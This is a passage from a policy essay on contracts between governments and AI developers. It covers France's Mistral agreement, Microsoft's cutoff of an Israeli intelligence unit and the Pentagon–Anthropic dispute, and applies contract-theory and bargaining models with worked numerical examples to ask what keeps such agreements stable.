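France has tried to avoid the problem by choosing a domestic supplier, Mistral AI. Its armed forces ministry reached a three-year framework agreement with the company in December 2025, according to Army Recognition. The ministry announced it on 8 January 2026, the day before Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into Pentagon contracts. Mistral's models and software are available to the armed services and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the ministry's own AI agency, AMIAD, will oversee the agreement.

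Marchandon reported Mistral's statement that its products would run on France's own infrastructure, "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies". If that control extends to the model weights, it protects France better than a contract clause forbidding the developer to disable its model, because Mistral could not switch off the current model, though it could still refuse to supply the next one.

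The cooperation has since moved closer to weapons and other equipment. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics and embedded systems, software that runs inside a device. A developer that works on embedded systems cannot rely on OpenAI's safeguard against fully autonomous weapons, which is to deploy models only through the cloud. Neither Mistral nor the ministry appears to have published any limits on use.

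A domestic company can still refuse its government, as Google and Anthropic, both American, refused the Pentagon. Mistral may be less likely to refuse, because it sells independence from foreign technology and would damage that business if it left the French army without a model. The drawback for France is that the most capable models come from American developers.

France gains protection from other governments' decisions. When Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, developers in India lost access overnight, as Constantin reports. A European army that had built its planning software on either model would have lost access too, even if it had no dispute with Anthropic. Microsoft's decision the previous September had already led some Israelis to question their military's dependence on American companies, according to Bet Levi (2025), in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200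 off its cloud and AI services*.

The French agreement can't be a result of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because France concluded it before the public break. It is also too recent to show whether it will last. France elects a president in 2027, while the agreement is still running, and a new government could prefer better American models or a larger role for Mistral. If other European countries choose domestic suppliers, the events of 2026 will probably have influenced them more than France's example did.

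### Foreign suppliers and terms agreed in advance

Microsoft switched off services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using during a war, which Anthropic never did to the Pentagon. Yet Israel's public response was far milder. Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, but Israel did not try this with Microsoft, and the two sides reportedly still wanted to renew their contract. Israel had less power over a foreign company with customers all over the world, and Microsoft had cut off only part of its service to one unit. The comparison suggests that Hegseth's fear of dependence was ordinary for a government, but that the attempt to damage Anthropic's wider business came from the powers and temperament of the people in office.

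The Israeli case also partly supports the Pentagon's argument. Anthropic's promise not to interfere in operations may have been sincere, but Microsoft's managers changed their minds within weeks of a newspaper article, while protesters were occupying Smith's office. A commander cannot know which supplier will face such pressure next. A foreign supplier adds another risk, because it must obey its own government and the laws of any country where it stores the data. Microsoft reportedly worried about legal trouble in Europe over the recordings on its servers there.

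Israel reduced these risks with Google and Amazon by setting its terms while five companies were competing for the work. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept those terms. The Pentagon, by contrast, already relied on Claude when it asked Anthropic to drop its limits.

Objections continued after the early agreement, but the agreement changed who could act on them. Google's employees kept protesting against Nimbus, and the company's managers could reply that the contract left them little choice. Customers and voters can read Google's usage policy but not the adjusted terms that replace it, so they can no longer tell which of the company's public promises still apply.

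Terms agreed in advance can also outlast the technology they were written for. According to Google's second internal report, Israel can extend Nimbus for up to 23 years, and Google has little opportunity to leave. The contract lets Israel use anything in the suppliers' catalogues. In 2021 that mostly meant storage, computing power and fairly simple AI tools, but the wording seems broad enough to cover any model that Google or Amazon adds later.

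## What keeps an agreement stable as models become more capable

Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon could run for decades, and nobody can predict everything AI models will be able to do by then. Much shorter agreements have the same problem, as the Pentagon and Anthropic found within months of making theirs. Economists and political scientists have long studied why some agreements survive such changes while others collapse. Most of their work is about factories, mines and wars, but the mechanisms apply to AI contracts too.

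### Who fills the gaps in a contract

Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that it is often impractical for a contract to provide for every situation that might matter. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it where the contract is silent. They call this power residual rights of control, meaning every right over the asset that the owner has not given away by contract.

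In their example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of books from a printer and then learns that it could sell more, but the contract has no provision for another print run. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more. The two will probably reach a deal, since both can profit, but a printer who owns the press can hold out for a bigger share of the profit.

The developer of a frontier model normally decides on any use the contract doesn't cover. If a 2025 contract covers summarising documents and the 2027 model can run a cyber operation on its own, the developer decides whether to offer that ability and on what terms. An "any lawful use" clause transfers most of these residual rights to the government, while the developer keeps the weights. The government can then decide on most lawful uses that neither side had thought of when they signed.

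Gaps in an agreement matter most when one side has invested in something that is worth much less outside the relationship. The other side can then demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. This can happen to either side of an AI contract, since a developer may spend more than a year getting security clearances that no commercial customer needs, and an agency may build its software around one model.

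One remedy is for the exposed party to buy the asset, but Grossman and Hart show that the seller then loses control and has less reason to invest in improving it. They conclude that one firm should buy another only if control improves the buyer's management more than losing control harms the seller's. For frontier models, this favours leaving the weights with the developer, whose work on the next model the government can't easily replace. It is a weaker argument against giving the government a copy of the current model.

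### How bargaining power shifts

In 1971, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described a pattern, which he called the obsolescing bargain, that often affected companies investing abroad in natural resources. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the first bargain favours the company because the government wants the investment. Once the company has built its facilities, the government can use them as leverage to insist on new terms. According to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), Vernon summed up the government's later attitude as "What have you done for me lately?"

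Unlike a mine, which cannot leave the country, an AI developer keeps producing something new that the government wants. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that where technology keeps changing, the bargain obsolesces very slowly and the company may even grow stronger. The original theory also has trouble explaining why governments stopped nationalising foreign companies' subsidiaries. Andersson notes that practically all of them did so within about five years, starting in the mid-1970s, even though their ability to run the subsidiaries themselves should have kept increasing.

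In AI, power has moved in both directions, first towards Anthropic and then, as its rivals signed agreements, towards the Pentagon.

These shifts can break a deal even if both sides fully understand them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states fight when both could avoid the war's losses by agreeing on its likely outcome in advance. One of his answers is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

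In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calculates how large a shift in power must be to cause war. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In his simplest case, with patient states, war follows if Δ × (1 − L) > L, where L is the share of the prize that fighting destroys and Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rising state's chance must jump by more than 25 percentage points before its rival prefers to fight now.

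This theory fits the timing of the Pentagon's February 2026 dispute with Anthropic poorly. xAI had just agreed to the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI was about to, so the Pentagon's position was likely to improve if it waited. Anthropic had more reason to hurry, because it could expect less bargaining power once its rivals were on the classified networks. A Pentagon official could still have reasoned this way, since Claude was spreading through military software and Anthropic's promise never to interfere in operations would be harder to rely on once the Pentagon depended on Claude.

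Fearon also suggests that a rising state can avoid this problem by giving up some of its new strength in advance, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating gains. A developer could similarly give the government a copy of its current model that it cannot take back.

### The value of future dealings

Many business agreements last even though no court could enforce them. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) call these agreements relational contracts in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. Each side keeps its word because it wants the other's future business. A developer's red line is usually a formal contract term. On a classified network, however, it may work much like a relational contract, because the developer would struggle to prove in court what an analyst had asked a model to do.

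In their model, a party that breaks its promise makes a one-off gain. The other side then refuses to enter any new informal agreement with it, and the two deal at arm's length for good. So a party keeps its word while

g ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (c − d)

where:

- g is the one-off gain from breaking the agreement
- c is the yearly value of keeping it
- d is the yearly value after a break
- δ is the weight the party gives to next year compared with this one

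The fraction adds up the weights of all future years. If δ is 0.8, next year counts for 0.8 of this year, the year after for 0.64, and so on, for a total of 4. Baker and colleagues write the same multiplier as 1/r, where r is an interest rate, so a δ of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 25%.

In this invented example, an intelligence agency has promised a developer that it won't run the developer's model on location records from data brokers. If the agency broke the promise, the developer would find out and withdraw its engineers and the agency's early access to new versions. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and δ is 0.8.

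| Situation | g | c − d | 4 × (c − d) | Does the agency keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the two sides sign | 30 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| The model becomes more capable | 75 | 15 | 60 | No |
| Rivals appear, but the model stays the same | 30 | 5 | 20 | No |

With a more capable model, an agency can extract much more information from the same records, so it has more to gain by breaking its promise. The developer's goodwill also becomes more valuable to the agency, but not by enough to offset that gain. When rival developers appear, the agency would gain just as much by breaking the promise, but it could replace most of what it would lose by turning to them.

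Greater capability doesn't have to break an agreement. If it had raised c − d to 20, the agency would have had 80 to lose and would have kept its word. The outcome depends on whether the disputed use gains value faster than the rest of the relationship. It could easily differ between Anthropic's two red lines, since better models make bulk surveillance more tempting but might remove the company's objection to autonomous weapons.

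The agency's patience matters just as much. With a δ of 0.9 the multiplier is 9, and the agency would keep its promise even with the more capable model (75 against 135). With a δ of 0.6 the multiplier is only 1.5, and the agency would break its promise in all three cases.

Baker and colleagues show that wide swings in a product's market price tempt the supplier to break an informal agreement when the price is high, and the customer to break it when the price is low. A developer short of computing power, for example, might neglect a government customer if companies were paying much more. Baker and colleagues see this as a reason for customers to buy their suppliers outright, which for a government would mean owning the model.

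They also find that the two sides can pool what they stand to lose, because a fixed payment can move value from one to the other. Suppose the developer would lose 20 a year from a break. It could cut its price by 4 a year, which would raise the agency's annual loss from a break (c − d) from 15 to 19. This would narrowly save the agreement, because the agency's temptation to break it is 75 and its total future loss would now be 76. But a payment cannot help if the two sides' temptations together exceed the total value of the relationship.

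### Several suppliers and replaceable models

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, discusses NSPM-11 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He describes the rapid addition of rival suppliers as a hedge against any single company becoming a choke point. This makes the government's supply of AI more secure.

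It may make each agreement less secure. Baker and colleagues found that even a mediocre fallback can rule out a better informal agreement, because both sides know they would lose little by breaking it. The third row of the example shows this.

However, the agency also has less reason to break its promise to one developer if a rival will analyse the location records. Suppose g falls to 15 while c − d falls to 5. The agreement holds (15 against 20), and the developer can truthfully say that the agency respects its limit. But the people in the records are no better off, because the agency has used a different model. Having several suppliers can therefore keep one developer's limit formally in place while removing most of its effect, unless the other suppliers insist on the same limit.

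Besides a list of suppliers, Wei and Shu want government software to convert every model's output into a common format before any other system uses it, so that military software never depends on one supplier's quirks. They also want a plan for working without a model. They would judge a purchase by whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon could not have passed this test with Claude in February 2026.

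Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, recommends models with published weights, because a government that holds the weights cannot lose them when a supplier changes its policy. He also wrote that these models had caught up with the frontier, but the best of them are now some months behind, so a government that relied on them would be giving up capability for control.

Replaceable models create the problem Grossman and Hart identified, because a developer that an agency can replace overnight has little reason to spend money on anything only that agency needs, such as a version for classified intelligence work. The agency could end up with five interchangeable models that are all mediocre at its job. This matters less for less specialised work, such as drafting reports, where the agency can use whatever developers build for their commercial customers anyway.

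### Review when capability crosses a set level

The parties could agree to reopen certain terms whenever a model passes a particular test, instead of guessing what models will do in five years. Moore and Hart analysed contracts with a built-in mechanism for revising their terms. NSPM-11 has a rough equivalent in its yearly review of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, although that review follows the calendar rather than test results and involves only the government.

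In the invented example, the parties could meet when the more capable model arrives and agree to allow searches of the location records with a judge's approval. The agency would then have less to gain by breaking the remaining limit. If g fell from 75 to 50, the agreement would hold again, because 50 is less than 60.

Frequent reviews would probably work better than rare ones. Powell discusses Fearon's result about two states bargaining over territory that also gives military strength. They never fight if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, but a sudden jump in power can start a war. In Powell's own version, the jump has to be fairly large. Likewise, several modest revisions to a contract should be safer than a single renegotiation after a model has transformed what the government can do. Developers don't always improve their models in small steps, though, and a new model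 could pass several tests at once.

Moore and Hart conclude that because the parties can always cancel their contract and negotiate another, the revisions they can usefully agree on in advance are severely limited. Suppose a clause keeps a ban on autonomous weapons until a model passes a reliability test. If the government could get better terms by negotiating a new contract, it would have little reason to wait for the result. Even so, a review could give both sides a respectable way to change their minds, which Anthropic and the Pentagon lacked.

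### Independent checking of use

The condition assumes that each side can see whether the other has kept its word, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If a developer has only a 50% chance of discovering a breach, the agency's expected loss from breaching is halved. The agreement held at signing because the agency stood to gain 30 and lose 40 from a breach. With an expected loss of only 20, it would fail, even though neither the model nor the market had changed.

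Wei and Shu propose that the government's own software record the model and version used, the prompts, any rule a request triggered, and what people did with the answer. Nguyen wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation, although he is mainly concerned with whether models work reliably. An inspector with a security clearance could combine the two proposals by checking the logs against the contract and telling the developer only whether the agency had complied.

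Officials might reasonably object that this lets an outsider see secret operations in order to protect a private company's conditions. The developer would worry about having to trust a report based on evidence it could not read, from an inspector whom the government had cleared and perhaps appointed. An inspector who worked for Congress might satisfy both sides better than one who worked for either party. But many disputes would be about what a word like "surveillance" means, which logs cannot settle.

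### Limits fixed by statute

In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen argues that contracts are no substitute for proper rules on military AI. She says the process for changing the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is too slow to keep up with the technology. She also notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Because a company negotiates the limits it cares about, other people's interests may go unprotected.

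Nguyen argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the authority to set these limits belongs with Congress, and that putting them into law would make the executive's current position a credible commitment. Legislation would also answer the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies. A developer would have less need for its own red line if the law already prohibited the use, and an official who ignored the limit would break the law as well as a contract.

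But Congress also has a commitment problem. Powell gives "the inability of one Congress to bind another" as a reason bargains fail. A later majority could repeal the limit just when a more capable model made repeal most attractive, though repeal would still be harder than rewriting a memo. Getting the limit passed is a greater difficulty, as the fate of the surveillance proposals for the 2027 defence bill suggests. Statutes are also usually even slower to change than directives, so a limit based on the models of 2026 could soon be too strict or too weak.

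### A forum for disputes

Vernon thought conflicts between governments and multinational companies were inevitable because both had legitimate but different goals. According to Eden, he proposed making the companies accountable to an international organisation that would write common rules and judge disputes. A version for military AI could be a standing panel of people with security clearances, whom the developer and the agency both help choose. The voluntary scheme for encryption research in 1981 had a similar committee, but the government appointed all its members.

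A panel could find out what had happened before either side decided the other had broken its word. For example, it could have asked the Anthropic executive to explain the remark that worried the Pentagon. It could also order a payment for a minor breach, so the parties would not have to choose between ignoring it and ending the relationship.

The panel would have to hear disputes after the event, since no commander can wait for a hearing during an attack. The government would also have to accept the panel's decisions. By 1998 Vernon himself doubted that the world was ready for a strong global agreement on multinational companies, "if it ever will be", and he thought existing treaties were easy to breach. A domestic panel would need less international cooperation, but a defense secretary who wanted to drop a supplier could ignore it. The panel would last only while both sides valued it more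 than winning a particular case.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that each side is a single person who receives all the gains and bears all the losses, but real officials and executives have only a share of each. Fearon deliberately sets aside leaders who profit from a war while others bear the losses, although he thinks they matter a great deal. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose to fight if winning helps it keep power, even when the country as a whole would do better to settle. Similarly, a defense secretary can gain politically from a public fight with a company while other agencies pay to replace its software. A chief executive can win the admiration of staff and customers by refusing the government's demands, while the company's partners lose contracts. Either would be more willing to break an agreement than their organisation's interests would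 suggest. An official who expects to leave within a year or two may also give little weight to what happens afterward.

Other companies and governments are watching too. Fearon notes that a state may fight a damaging war over a small issue because conceding would make it look weak to others. The Pentagon's worry that other developers would also ask for limits could make g very large, even if the Pentagon never intended to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. This worry explains the break better than the value of those uses does. Reputation can also hold an agreement together, because a government that treats one supplier harshly may frighten others away. Rosen warned that the designation of Anthropic could have this effect, but eight companies soon had agreements for classified work.

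Each side may also not know how much the other would lose. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) examines a buyer that hides how good its fallback is. If the buyer sets the terms, it wants the fallback to look poor, so that the supplier believes its promises and works hard. If the supplier sets the terms, the buyer wants the fallback to look good, to get a better deal. Officials' statements about how easily they could replace Claude are therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

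Finally, Baker and colleagues leave out the parts of an agreement that courts can enforce. They acknowledge that formal and informal terms work side by side, and mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and its main union whose important gaps the two sides covered informally. Enforcement can change the result. In the invented example with the more capable model, if the developer were certain to win 20 in damages, the agency's gain from breaking its promise would fall from 75 to 55. That is below the 60 needed to make breaking it worthwhile, so the agreement would survive. If the developer had only an even chance of winning, the expected gain would be 65, and the agency would break its promise.
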